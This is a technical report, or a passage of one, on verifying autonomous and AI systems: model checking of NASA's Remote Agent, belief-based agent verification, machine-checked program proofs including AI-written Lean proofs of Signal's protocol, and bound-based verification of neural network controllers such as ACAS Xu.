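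### Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

NASA launched the probe Deep Space 1 in October 1998 to test twelve new technologies. One of them was Remote Agent, the first artificial intelligence software to control a spacecraft. Operators normally send a spacecraft a detailed, timed list of commands, but they gave Remote Agent goals for a certain period and let it work out the details. Remote Agent had three main parts: a planner, an "Executive" that carried out the plans, and a program that diagnosed failures.

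The Executive ran many tasks at once, and their steps could interleave differently from run to run. In Pecheur's example of why this is hard to test, two tasks each read a shared number and write back that number plus one. If the number starts at 0, the result is 2 when one task finishes before the other begins, but 1 when both read the number before either writes. A tester could get 2 in every one of a thousand runs because the order that gives 1 never occurred.

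In April and May 1997, while Remote Agent was still in development, a group at Ames checked part of the Executive with SPIN, a model checker from Bell Labs. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues explain how SPIN works in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*. SPIN turns the negation of a requirement into a small automaton that accepts only runs that violate the requirement. It then searches for a run that both the automaton and the model of the program allow. If there is none, the requirement holds.

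The group first had to translate about 3,000 lines of LISP code into a 500-line model with only a few tasks. This took 12 person-weeks over six calendar weeks, while the checking took about one week. Each search covered 3,000 to 200,000 states and took 0.5 to 20 seconds. Almost all the effort therefore went into deciding what to search, which people did by hand. The group did not prove that the model kept all of the program's errors, and acknowledged that it may have lost some.

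The part they checked manages conflicts between tasks. A task that needs the camera on, for example, records this in a lock table so that no other task can turn the camera off. A background program called the daemon compares the table with a database of conditions on board. If the camera goes off anyway, the tasks that depend on it have to stop. The group checked two requirements. Every task had to release its locks before it ended, and every broken condition had to lead to a warning:

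□(property broken → ◇tasks informed)

The search revealed five errors. One violated the first requirement and three violated the second. These four occurred because tasks alternated in ways the programmers hadn't expected. The fifth only made the program execute some code twice. Remote Agent's programmers thought they probably would not have found these errors without the search.

One of the errors was in how the daemon went to sleep. When it had nothing left to do, it checked a counter of new events and, if the counter had not changed, slept until the next event woke it. In SPIN's counterexample, an event arrived after the check but before the daemon fell asleep, so the event did not wake it and the tasks never received their warning. The group proposed putting the check and the sleep into a *critical section*, a stretch of code during which no other task can run.

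Remote Agent took control of the spacecraft on the morning of 17 May 1999. By about seven o'clock the next morning, it had failed to switch off the ion engine as planned. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, who worked on the project, report in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (1999) that the spacecraft was healthy but the Executive appeared to be blocked. The team used the Executive's low-level commands to collect data, stopped the experiment, and found the cause by late afternoon. Two tasks were in *deadlock*, each waiting for an event that only the other could produce. One had checked its event counter and suspended itself just as the event arrived.

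SPIN had found the same error two years earlier in the daemon, a different part of the Executive. This time the error was in code that the programmers had written after the 1997 check ended, and nobody had checked that code in the same way. Havelund and colleagues explain that their task in 1997 was to evaluate the method, not to verify all of Remote Agent, which they also lacked the resources to do.

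In JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), the computer scientist Nicola Muscettola says that the team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing the deadlock. The tests did find many other bugs. Nayak and colleagues count more than 800 in six months, although Havelund and colleagues give 100 to 200 in 18 months. But testers do not control the order in which tasks alternate, which depends on the operating system and on whatever else the computer is doing, so thousands of runs on the ground can miss an order that occurs on the first day in space.

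The Ames group then tested whether its methods could have caught the error. On Friday 21 May, the flight team gave the group the Executive's source code without revealing where the fault was. The group knew only that it involved communication between a planner process and an Executive process. Half of the group read the code that afternoon and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. On Saturday they gave these lines to the other half, without explaining what they suspected. The second half wrote a small model in Java, which a program called Java PathFinder translated for SPIN. By Sunday morning they had a counterexample with the same deadlock.

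The exercise is weaker evidence for automatic search than it may appear, because people chose the 700 lines by reading the code, and members of both halves recognised the pattern from 1997. SPIN's contribution was to confirm that the suspected fault could cause a deadlock.

The program's event counter can grow without limit, which would have made the number of states infinite, so the group's model counted 0, 1, 2 and then returned to 0. After three quick events, a task in the model would read the same count as before and continue as if nothing had happened, an error the real task would not make. The group later used an abstraction tool to replace the counter with a yes/no value for whether the task's copy of the count still matched the current count. If the two match, a new event makes them differ. Where the tool cannot determine the answer, the search tries both possibilities. The tool uses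 an automatic logic checker to ensure that the simplified program covers everything the original can do.

The flight team wrote a correction within hours, but the mission's managers decided not to send it because they thought it had not been tested enough. Remote Agent ran for another six hours that Friday with the error still in it, and the deadlock did not recur. The managers could take this risk because a single command, from the ground or from the spacecraft's own fault protection, could shut Remote Agent down. That command let them intervene whether or not anyone had verified the software.

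### Checking the program itself

*Program model checking* removes most of the work of translating a program into a model by hand. The tool runs the actual program, returns to each point where something could have gone differently, and tries the alternatives. A later version of Java PathFinder does this with a modified version of the software that executes Java programs. This method is much slower than searching a simplified model because every step executes real code.

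*Verifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) describes an extension called AJPF for programs that make decisions using beliefs, desires and intentions. A *belief* is a stored statement about the agent or its surroundings, which may be false. *Desires* are long-term goals, and *intentions* are the goals the agent is currently pursuing. The programmer also writes plans and specifies when each one applies. *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2016) presents such plans for cars that join a convoy. One applies when a car has the goal of joining, believes that the convoy's leader has agreed, and does not yet believe that it has changed lane. The program then sets speed and steering to manual, starts the lane change, and waits until it believes the car has changed lane.

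Fisher, Dennis and Webster chose this design because the reasons for a choice appear in the program, whereas the reasons for a neural network's actions are often opaque. Recording these reasons can also help explain the choice to users. The design makes the search easier too, because a separate control system steers the vehicle and handles the continuous measurements. The agent receives only simple reports, such as whether another vehicle has come too close, so it has far fewer states than an agent that reasoned with exact distances.

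### What the agent chooses and what happens

A safety requirement usually has the form □¬bad, meaning that nothing bad ever happens. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) replaces this with □B¬bad, where B means "the agent believes", to show that the agent never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe. AJPF therefore runs the agent with every combination of reports and messages that its program can receive, whether or not the combination could occur in reality. The result covers the agent's choices for any information it might receive, but not what happens after the agent acts.

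Fisher, Dennis and Webster give two reasons for stopping there. First, nobody can model the real world exactly. A proof that a robot will never hit anyone depends on assumptions about floors, brakes and pedestrians, and Dennis and colleagues warn that these may be buried so deep in a model that even its builders overlook them. Second, we judge people in a similar way. We consider a driver safe if she is competent and makes the safest decision she can with the information she has, even if an accident follows. Aircraft safety assessments usually assume that a pilot will try to keep the aircraft safe, but an inspector can check whether an agent of this kind will try to do so.

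Their approach also separates accidents from deliberate harm. In one of their examples, a robot searches for survivors after an earthquake. They verified that whenever the robot believes it can leave an area, it believes either that it has found a person or that the area is empty. The robot may still leave a survivor behind if its sensors miss them under the rubble. Fisher, Dennis and Webster would not call that decision incorrect, because it was the best one the robot could make with the information it had.

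A correct decision based on false beliefs does not help the survivor, and it would not keep the delivery robot from driving into the glass door. Fisher, Dennis and Webster recognise that somebody also has to establish how accurate the agent's beliefs are, but they leave this to other methods. When those beliefs come from a neural network, the part that AJPF does not check is also the hardest to understand. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, recommends using explicit rules for high-level decisions and limiting neural networks to tasks that suit them, such as recognising objects. He calls the difference between the designers' model of the surroundings and the surroundings themselves the *reality gap*.

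Requirements about beliefs have another weakness. Suppose an agent must turn whenever it believes another aircraft is approaching. A faulty agent that never forms this belief meets the requirement, so the inspector has to add a second one, that a sensor report of an approaching aircraft always produces the belief.

Searching every state of a decision-making program finds real errors. Fisher, Dennis and Webster tried to verify that an agent controlling a satellite would always eventually return it to its path if a broken fuel line pushed it away. The check failed and led them to several bugs. For example, if the satellite received a message to move elsewhere while it was recovering, the agent could try to go to two places at once.

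### Pilotless aircraft and the Rules of the Air

Aviation authorities expect an unmanned aircraft to behave at least as safely as one with a pilot, which is difficult to define. Fisher, Dennis and Webster started from Britain's Rules of the Air, which tell human pilots what to do. They wrote an agent to fly an aircraft, along with simple simulations of its sensors, its navigation system and air traffic control, and expressed three of the rules as formulas:

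- *Collision avoidance.* If the agent believes that something is approaching head-on, it believes that the aircraft's direction is to the right.
- *Turns near an aerodrome.* If the agent believes that it is changing heading near an aerodrome and does not believe that anyone has told it otherwise, it does not believe that its direction is to the right.
- *Taxiing.* If the agent believes that it is taxiing, it believes that it has permission.

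AJPF verified all three rules. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) also lists SPIN among the tools for the aircraft project. These rules are a very small part of what a pilot has to follow, and translating them into formulas takes judgement. For instance, the original rule for aerodromes requires left turns, while the formula only excludes right turns.

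The first two formulas can also conflict. Suppose the aircraft is changing heading near an aerodrome when another comes straight towards it, and air traffic control has given no instructions. The first formula requires the agent to believe that its direction is to the right, and the second forbids this, so both can hold only if the model never produces that situation. A human pilot would probably put avoiding a collision first, but somebody has to write that priority into a program. Fisher, Dennis and Webster note that verification can reveal inconsistencies in the rules themselves, which is useful to the people who write them.

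### Convoys of cars

Kamali and colleagues applied the same approach to platoons, convoys in which a person drives the first vehicle and the others follow automatically. To join in the middle, a car sends a request to the leader, whose agent tells the car that will be behind it to open a gap of about 17 metres. After the leader agrees, the joining car's driver changes lane by hand. Automatic speed control then brings the car closer to the one in front, and automatic steering starts when they are less than 20 metres apart. Finally, the gap shrinks to about 5 metres. If these steps happen in the wrong order, a car could end up steering itself in the wrong lane.

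One requirement was that a car must never start changing lane unless it has received the leader's agreement. AJPF checked such requirements on the code that controls the cars in simulation, and verifying one agent took around 12 hours. AJPF had to try every combination of beliefs and messages, so searching a whole platoon's code was infeasible. It also could not check how long anything took.

Kamali and colleagues therefore divided the problem. They analysed the whole platoon with Uppaal, a model checker for systems with clocks, after replacing each agent with a simple model of the messages it sends and receives. Uppaal checked a leader and three following vehicles in less than 3 seconds. It confirmed, for example, that a successful join takes between 50 and 90 seconds. No requirement mixed an agent's beliefs with timing, so Kamali and colleagues could prove that the two sets of results together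 cover the whole system.

The proof depends on the accuracy of the simplified models. Kamali and colleagues built the Uppaal models by hand and then used AJPF to check that the agents' code matched the order of events in those models. They also assumed that the leader handles one request at a time and that cars always adjust their distance on schedule, though a lane change could take too long. They left the steering and speed controllers to standard engineering methods.

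The most serious omission from the verified code is a pair of procedures that a platoon needs when messages between the cars arrive late. One keeps the platoon safe during the delay, and the other breaks it up if the delay cannot be fixed. When Kamali and colleagues added these procedures to the agent, the number of states grew so much that AJPF could not verify any requirement.

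## Proving properties of software without listing its cases

A *program proof* is a computer-checked mathematical argument that code meets its specification. It covers all cases at once, just as algebra shows that (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b² for every pair of numbers without testing each pair. It therefore avoids the growth in states that kept AJPF from checking the full convoy agent.

### A speed limiter

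Suppose the delivery robot's route planner asks for a speed in whole centimetres per second, and another part of the program sets a cap, which is lower when the corridor is busy. The robot speeds up one step at a time so that parcels don't slide about:

```
v := 0
while v < wanted and v < cap:
    v := v + 1
    set the motors to v
return v
```

The engineer wants to prove that the speed never exceeds the cap. She begins with a *precondition*, which states what must be true when the code starts. Here, the cap must be a whole number and must not be negative. The *postcondition* states what must be true when the code finishes, which is 0 ≤ v ≤ cap. To get from one to the other, she needs a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true before the loop begins and remains true after every pass through it. In this program 0 ≤ v ≤ cap will do, and the proof has three steps:

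1. At the start v is 0 and the cap is at least 0, so the invariant holds.
2. Suppose it holds before some pass. The pass happens only if v < cap, and since both are whole numbers, v + 1 ≤ cap. The invariant therefore holds after the pass too.
3. When the loop stops, the invariant still holds, and it is the same statement as the postcondition.

These steps cover every possible cap and every speed the planner could request, which is infinitely many cases. They also show where the proof depends on caps being whole numbers. If the cap could be 2.5, step 2 would fail, because a robot moving at speed 2 would speed up to 3. A tester who tried a million whole-number caps would never see this fault.

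Hoare's original rules do not establish whether a program stops. This program does stop, because the difference between the cap and v shrinks by 1 on every pass and cannot fall below 0. But a program that always returned 0 would also meet the postcondition, so the engineer adds a requirement: if the wanted speed is not negative, v must end up equal to the wanted speed or the cap, whichever is smaller. Proving this requires a stronger invariant that includes v ≤ wanted. The loop stops only when v has reached one of the two limits, and the invariant ensures that v has not exceeded either.

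The robot's main control cycle never ends, but the same reasoning works there. If a statement is true when the robot is switched on, and every cycle preserves it, then it is true after every cycle of every run. Such a statement is called an invariant. Rice's theorem still applies, so no tool can find a suitable invariant for every correct program, but checking a complete proof is routine.

Larger programs need a way to keep proofs separate. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes the usual method, which gives each public function a contract of preconditions ("requires" clauses) and postconditions ("ensures" clauses). A programmer who calls the speed limiter has to prove that her cap is a non-negative whole number, and can then rely on the result without reading the loop. A second component adds its own proof to the total, whereas in an exhaustive search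 its states would multiply those of the first.

### Two landmarks that people proved by hand

The *kernel* is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and decides which program may use which memory. A fault there can undermine every other program on the machine. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) presented a kernel of about 8,700 lines of C and a proof that its specification allows everything the C code can do. This is the formula L_R ⊆ L_P from the beginning of this report, proved for real system software. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes or writes outside its own memory. The team found more than 140 faults in the C code while working on the proof.

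The effort took roughly twenty person-years, according to *Pre-QED* (2026), which discusses what software engineers should prove now that machines can write proofs. In 2009 the theorem also depended on the team's assumptions that the C compiler translated the code correctly, that several hundred lines of assembly code and the start-up code were correct, and that the processor behaved as its manual describes. A proof's *trusted base* is everything that must be right for the proof to hold of the real system. It always includes the specification and the program that checks the proof.

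CompCert, a C compiler by Xavier Leroy and his colleagues in France, addresses one item on that list. *Formal Verification of a Realistic Compiler* (Leroy, 2009) describes a machine-checked proof that the assembly code CompCert produces behaves as the C program does, provided the C program has a defined meaning. The project took about six person-years. The proof doesn't rule out errors in the C program itself, so if that program sends the robot into a wall, the compiled code will too.

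Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested this proof by feeding randomly generated programs to CompCert and a range of other compilers. They found hundreds of bugs in the ordinary compilers, but in CompCert they found errors only in parts that the proof did not cover. After CompCert's developers fixed these, about six years of processor time revealed no more wrongly translated code. This is good evidence that a proof can prevent the errors it rules out, and that the remaining faults tend to be in the parts it does not cover.

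### Bugs in proved systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs at those edges in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. They examined three systems in which several computers cooperate over a network, each with a proof from a different research project. They found 16 bugs by reading and testing the code. Some crashed servers, and some gave clients wrong results.

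None of the bugs was in the protocols that the proofs covered, although protocols of this kind are notoriously easy to get wrong. Most were at the interface between proved code and the operating system or network. For example, a restarting server that could not open its saved data carried on as if it had never saved any, because the proof had assumed that opening a file fails only if the file does not exist. Other bugs were in the specifications, one of which did not require a server to carry out each client request exactly once. The rest were in the verification tools, including one that reported success after the prover had crashed.

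The delivery robot could have a similar interface bug. Suppose the speed limiter returns 40, meaning 40 centimetres per second, but the motor controller reads it as decimetres per second. The robot then drives at 4 metres per second, about as fast as a person runs, even though the limiter's proof is still correct.

Fonseca and colleagues concluded that testers can concentrate on the assumptions behind a proof, because these take up much less code than the system itself. A toolkit built on this idea automatically detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

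### Signal and AlphaProof Code

Twenty person-years is far too much work for most software. In November 2026, Google DeepMind published the strongest evidence so far that the work required is falling. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) describes how AI agents proved security properties of libsignal, the reference implementation of the protocol that encrypts messages in Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages.

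The proofs cover two parts of it. The first is a handshake called PQXDH, in which two people agree on a secret key, even if one of them is offline. The second is the Triple Ratchet, which keeps changing the keys as the conversation goes on. Chaudhuri and colleagues establish four properties:

- *Handshake secrecy*: no outsider learns the key that the two people agree on.
- *Authentication*: each of them is really communicating with the other.
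- *Forward secrecy*: a thief who steals the current keys cannot read earlier messages.
- *Post-compromise security*: once the thief has lost access, new keys shut him out of later messages.

The agents proved these properties of the compiled machine code that an Arm processor executes, not of the source code. The proofs therefore rely on the accuracy of a formal description of what each processor instruction does to registers and memory, rather than on the correctness of the compiler. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that the description also includes system calls and the behaviour of Linux processes.

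Researchers and AI models turned Signal's security goals into specifications in Lean, a programming language in which people can also state and prove theorems. Human experts reviewed every specification, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026). Agents built on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon model then searched for proofs without supervision. The system kept a proof only if Lean's checker accepted it as a proof of the approved specification. Other agents audited the result and flagged about one per cent of the codebase for people to look at again.

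The result is about 6.5 million lines of Lean. The summary accompanying *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) gives the figure as "over three million", without explaining the difference. Tom's Hardware splits the larger figure into 1.2 million lines on the reasoning behind the protocol and 5.3 million on whether the machine instructions carry it out. All of this depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description (520 pages at fifty lines a page) that no proof supports, so somebody has to get them right.

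The agents found no new vulnerabilities in the parts they analysed. That could mean that the code is good or that the specifications were too weak to expose its flaws. To test this, the researchers took a separate copy of the code and put back two old bugs that Signal had fixed long before. In both cases the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure, so the specifications were strong enough to expose these bugs. But the team knew about both bugs in advance, and two successes are little evidence that the specifications would expose mistakes nobody has thought of yet.

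The whole project took four weeks. This is not directly comparable with seL4's twenty person-years, because it is calendar time for a team of specialists with many agents, and Google has not disclosed the cost. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* also reports that earlier verification work on Signal's code helped speed up the analysis. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes some of that earlier work, a set of proofs about the core of one new component. These proofs run again whenever Signal's engineers change the code, and they raise an error if a change breaks an invariant. The theorems from the four-week project concern one compiled program, so the next release of libsignal will need its own.

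### What lies outside the Signal proofs

The agents analysed a *harness*, a small program that calls libsignal's functions, rather than all of libsignal. The harness covered only one-to-one sessions and messaging, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), which makes Tom's Hardware's description of the proof as "complete" too generous. The library code inside the harness was unmodified, so the result applies to real Signal code, but only as the harness uses it. *Pre-QED* warns more generally that a library can be labelled "verified" because of a theorem about a single sequence of calls.

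The proofs also don't cover the most basic cryptographic operations. Libnanews' *Signal* says they represent these operations by contracts and assumptions. Nobody has proved that the mathematical problems behind modern encryption are hard, so any proof of this kind has to take some of that on trust. According to Signal's own documentation, PQXDH keeps messages secret even from an attacker with a future quantum computer, but its mutual authentication still depends on an older assumption, which such a computer might break.

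The theorems do not cover everything around the library. An attacker could tamper with the Signal app so that it copied messages before encrypting them, or keep permanent control of the phone, without violating any of the theorems. Swarat Chaudhuri, one of the researchers, said that "there is a long distance to go" before the method covers all the world's software, according to The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal's encryption*.

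### Trusting a proof that nobody can read

Reading the Signal proofs at one line per second would take about 75 days without sleep. Mathematicians also face proofs too long to read. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had found the proof with the help of the company's model Claude, and it is roughly 17 million lines of Lean. The non-profit that develops Lean ran the checker and declared "full confidence" in the result the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

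A proof may take great ingenuity to find, but checking it only requires confirming that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. In Lean, a small part of the code called the kernel does this checking. The kernel is an ordinary program with no machine learning in it, and it checks a proof the same way whether a person or an AI model wrote it. People can study the kernel, and programmers have rewritten it in several languages so that a bug in one version would probably make its results differ from those of the others.

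Most known dangers come from ways to bypass the kernel. *AXLE* (2026), which presents online tools for working with Lean, explains that a file can compile without proving what its author intended. For instance, the author can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, or add an axiom that assumes the conclusion. AXLE's verification tool rejects both, but it does not defend against files that use Lean's more advanced features to insert unchecked statements. Stricter, slower tools are designed to catch those files.

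Proofs may also bypass the kernel for speed. The proof in *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) needs so much calculation that it relies on compiled programs, whose answers Lean accepts without a kernel check. Trusting the proof therefore also means trusting two compilers and an arithmetic library. The paper reports a toy example in which the compiled program came from an outdated definition and Lean accepted a proof of "False", a contradiction from which anyone can prove any statement.

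Even a perfect checker can't detect that a theorem is the wrong one to prove. In *CompCert4Lean* (2026), AI agents working in parallel moved CompCert and its proofs from an older proof language into Lean in six weeks. If an agent mistranslates a definition, other agents build on the mistake, and Lean will correctly accept their proofs of a statement nobody meant to prove. DeepMind's researchers, quoted by Tom's Hardware, similarly write that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove", and that most of their effort went into specifications.

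People therefore have to read the specification, but they can leave much of the rest to machines. A large proof contains thousands of intermediate claims, and *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* explains why agents may write these freely. As long as people set the contracts of the public functions, a bad intermediate claim can make the proof fail but cannot weaken the final theorem. Instead of millions of lines, people then need to read only the contracts, the definitions they use and the assumptions behind them. For Signal, that is still 26,000 lines, three times the length of seL4's C code, and a reviewer needs to know both cryptography and Lean to judge them.

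A proof of this kind also lacks the explanation Hoare hoped for. Someone who follows the three steps for the speed limiter learns why it never exceeds its cap, but nobody will gain that kind of understanding from 6.5 million lines. The proof does provide assurance, though a Signal user who once had to trust the programmers now has to trust the experts who approved the specifications. I think that is still a gain, because the specifications are public and much shorter than the proof, so other experts can check them for mistakes.

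### What proofs cover in an autonomous system

Engineers can prove properties of a good deal of a robot's software this way. Its operating system can be seL4, a compiler like CompCert can translate its control code, and its messages to other machines can use a protocol with security proofs, like Signal's. In a programme run until 2017 by DARPA, the American defence research agency, engineers put seL4 into the mission computer of an unmanned Boeing helicopter. They then gave professional attackers control of one compartment of its software, and the attackers could not break out into the rest. The proof limited the damage that compartment could do, though it did not make the compartment itself trustworthy.

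Proofs can cover code that does not exist yet, which matters for agents that write programs as they work. *SafeJIT* (2026) presents an engine that translates programs into machine code while they are running. AI agents guided by one researcher built the engine and its proof in four weeks. The theorem covers the machine code that the engine produces for every well-formed function. The proof is about 75 times the size of the engine's C code, which makes it impractically long for people to write. It shows that the translated code is safe, but not that the function does what it should, such as sending a customer's parcel to the right address.

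The learned part of a robot is much harder to verify this way. An engineer can prove that the code running a neural network multiplies and adds the weights correctly, but this only shows that the robot computes what its training produced. To prove that the network recognises obstacles, she would need a postcondition such as "the output is 'obstacle' exactly when something is in the way". Nobody knows how to write "something is in the way" as a condition on the brightness of several million pixels. Engineers can state narrower requirements, such as that small changes to an image never change the answer, but these require different methods.

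The missing postcondition also affects the parts that have been proved correct. Suppose the delivery robot sets its speed cap according to how much free space its camera network reports. The network reports an empty corridor when the robot is in front of the glass door, so the cap is high. The robot then hits the glass, even though the speed limiter keeps to the cap and the operating system keeps the limiter's memory safe, as proved.

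## Checking neural network controllers over whole ranges of inputs

An engineer can print the code and all the weights of the delivery robot's camera network, but she cannot check its behaviour on every possible image. A grey image of 64 by 64 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, can take 2^32768 forms, a number with 9,865 digits. Model checkers can search hand-written programs partly because engineers leave out details that the rules don't use, such as the battery level. In a network, almost every pixel can affect almost every later value, so engineers can leave out little.

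*Neural network verification* works with ranges of inputs instead of single ones. The engineer chooses a region X of inputs, usually by setting a lowest and a highest value for each number the network receives, and a set S of safe outputs. If f is the function the network computes, she asks whether

f(X) ⊆ S,

which means that every input in the region leads to a safe output. This looks like the formula L_R ⊆ L_P for a robot that meets its specification, but it covers a single decision instead of an endless run. The tool returns a proof, a counterexample (an input in X with an output outside S), or no verdict if it runs out of time.

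The region X can describe a situation, such as an object being close to the robot. For a network that sets the robot's speed from a few sensor readings, X could contain every combination of readings in which the nearest object is less than 50 centimetres away, and S could contain only speeds close to zero. For a camera network, engineers usually start from one photograph, let every pixel become slightly lighter or darker, and require the answer to stay the same. This requirement is called *local robustness*.

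### Two units and three ways to bound them

Many networks are built from units that add up weighted inputs and then apply a function called ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. A unit is *active* if its sum is positive and *inactive* otherwise. Take a network with just two such units:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

Both inputs lie between 0 and 1. Suppose y is a speed, and the engineer wants to prove that it never exceeds 1.5.

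*Interval bounds* are the simplest method. Since x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, the first unit's output lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of the second unit, so y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too high to prove the requirement, because the method treats the two units as independent even though they can never both be active.

The engineer can remove the error by splitting the problem into two cases. If x₁ is at least x₂, the second unit outputs 0 and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₁ is smaller, the first unit outputs 0 and y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. The inputs x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 give y = 1, so the true maximum is 1 and the requirement holds.

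*Linear bounds* avoid the split here by recording how each unit depends on the inputs. For any z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2, because the straight line lies on or above the bent curve. Adding the bounds for the two units gives

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1.

The inputs cancel, which they could not do when the method kept only a lowest and a highest value. In larger networks the straight lines leave some error at each layer, so tools still have to split, but much less often.

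*Branch and bound* combines these steps. The tool computes bounds for the whole region and stops if they prove the requirement. Otherwise it looks for a counterexample. If it finds none, it splits the problem, either by dividing the region or by fixing one unit as active in one case and inactive in the other. It then repeats the process on each part, dropping those whose bounds prove the requirement.

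A network with n units has up to 2^n patterns of active and inactive units, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Within one pattern the whole network is a linear function, which is easy to check, so the search always finishes in principle. It is practical only if the bounds eliminate nearly all the patterns.

No known method avoids this growth for every network. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that checking such requirements on ReLU networks is *NP-complete*, which means that a fast method for all cases would also give fast methods for a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. The proof uses ReLU units to build logical operations. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are each 1 for "true" or 0 for "false", then 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) is 1 when at least one of them is true and 0 when none is. A network can contain thousands of these expressions, and deciding whether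 some input makes them all equal 1 is a famously hard logic problem.

### Collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft

Katz and colleagues tested their method on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to avoid another aircraft. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which worried developers because certified aircraft computers have little memory. The developers trained 45 small networks to replace the table, and together these took up less than 3 megabytes.

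Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers. It receives five numbers: the distance to the intruder, two angles and the two speeds. It then scores five pieces of advice, which are "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. Engineers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but such tests don't check the inputs between the tested points.

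Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities. It searches for an input that violates the requirement, starting from trial values that may contradict one another, for instance by giving a unit a negative output. It repairs these contradictions one at a time, and splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough for the bounds to settle all the others.

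| Requirement | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear" stays below a set limit | 45 | Holds for 41, no verdict for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear" (two versions) | 42 | Holds for all | 11 hours |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Holds | 5 hours |
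| If the aircraft are far apart in height, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No verdict | Ran out of time |
| If they are far apart in height and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |

The violation in the last row was a real fault. The network's output differed from the table it was meant to replace, as simulations had already suggested, and the developers planned to retrain it. In another case, the fault was in the requirement that "clear" should never be the worst option when the intruder is distant and slow. Reluplex found violations in 35 networks, but the developers then decided that this behaviour was acceptable because the system is designed to favour repeating its previous advice.

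Katz and colleagues also checked local robustness around five arbitrary inputs to one network. The time needed depended heavily on how much the input was allowed to change. At one input, proving robustness took 6 seconds for the smallest change they tried and about four hours for a change ten times as large.

Engineers can also compare runs, which they can't do with a requirement that applies to each run separately. They place two copies of the network side by side, give them slightly different inputs, and require their outputs to be close. This covers all inputs at once, but it doubles the number of units, and Katz and colleagues managed it only for small networks.

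These results show that the networks give the expected advice in certain situations, but none of them shows that two aircraft will not collide. Whether the advice keeps the aircraft apart depends on how they move afterwards, which Katz and colleagues left for later work.

### The verification competition

Checking the ACAS Xu networks from 2017 is now routine. In the annual competition for verification tools, the organisers allow 116 seconds for each requirement (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). That year's winner, α,β-CROWN, uses linear bounds and branch and bound on graphics processors. It settled 2,575 problems in the main part of the competition, proving 1,493 and finding counterexamples for 1,082. These counts are weak evidence of how often a tool would succeed on an engineer's own network, because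 the people who propose problems often remove the easy ones.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the competition had 3,618 problems on 553 networks. α,β-CROWN won again. Second place went to vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University produced in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The scoring only partly checks whether the tools themselves are correct. Tools earn 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one, but the organisers usually don't know the correct answers in advance. A tool that claims a proof where none exists loses points only if a competitor finds a counterexample.

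Some of the problems test the tools themselves. One set contains only false requirements, each with a counterexample that ordinary searches are likely to miss, so any tool that reports a proof probably has a bug. Kaulen and colleagues eventually want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check. Engineers could then trust a small checker, as they do with Lean, instead of a large verifier that nobody has proved correct.

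The largest network in the 2026 competition is VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million weights and 150,528 input values. Its requirements cover input changes ranging from a single altered pixel to small alterations in every pixel. Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty, because a large network with a tiny input region can be easier to check than a small network with a wide one. In one set of problems, for example, the network must keep recognising the same object while a camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre.

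The competition also includes two vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models. Their proposers had to make them much smaller than usual, with at most 76,000 weights. The two networks classify only about 60 per cent of unaltered test images correctly. A robustness proof shows that a network's answer stays the same under the alterations it covers, but that answer may still be wrong.

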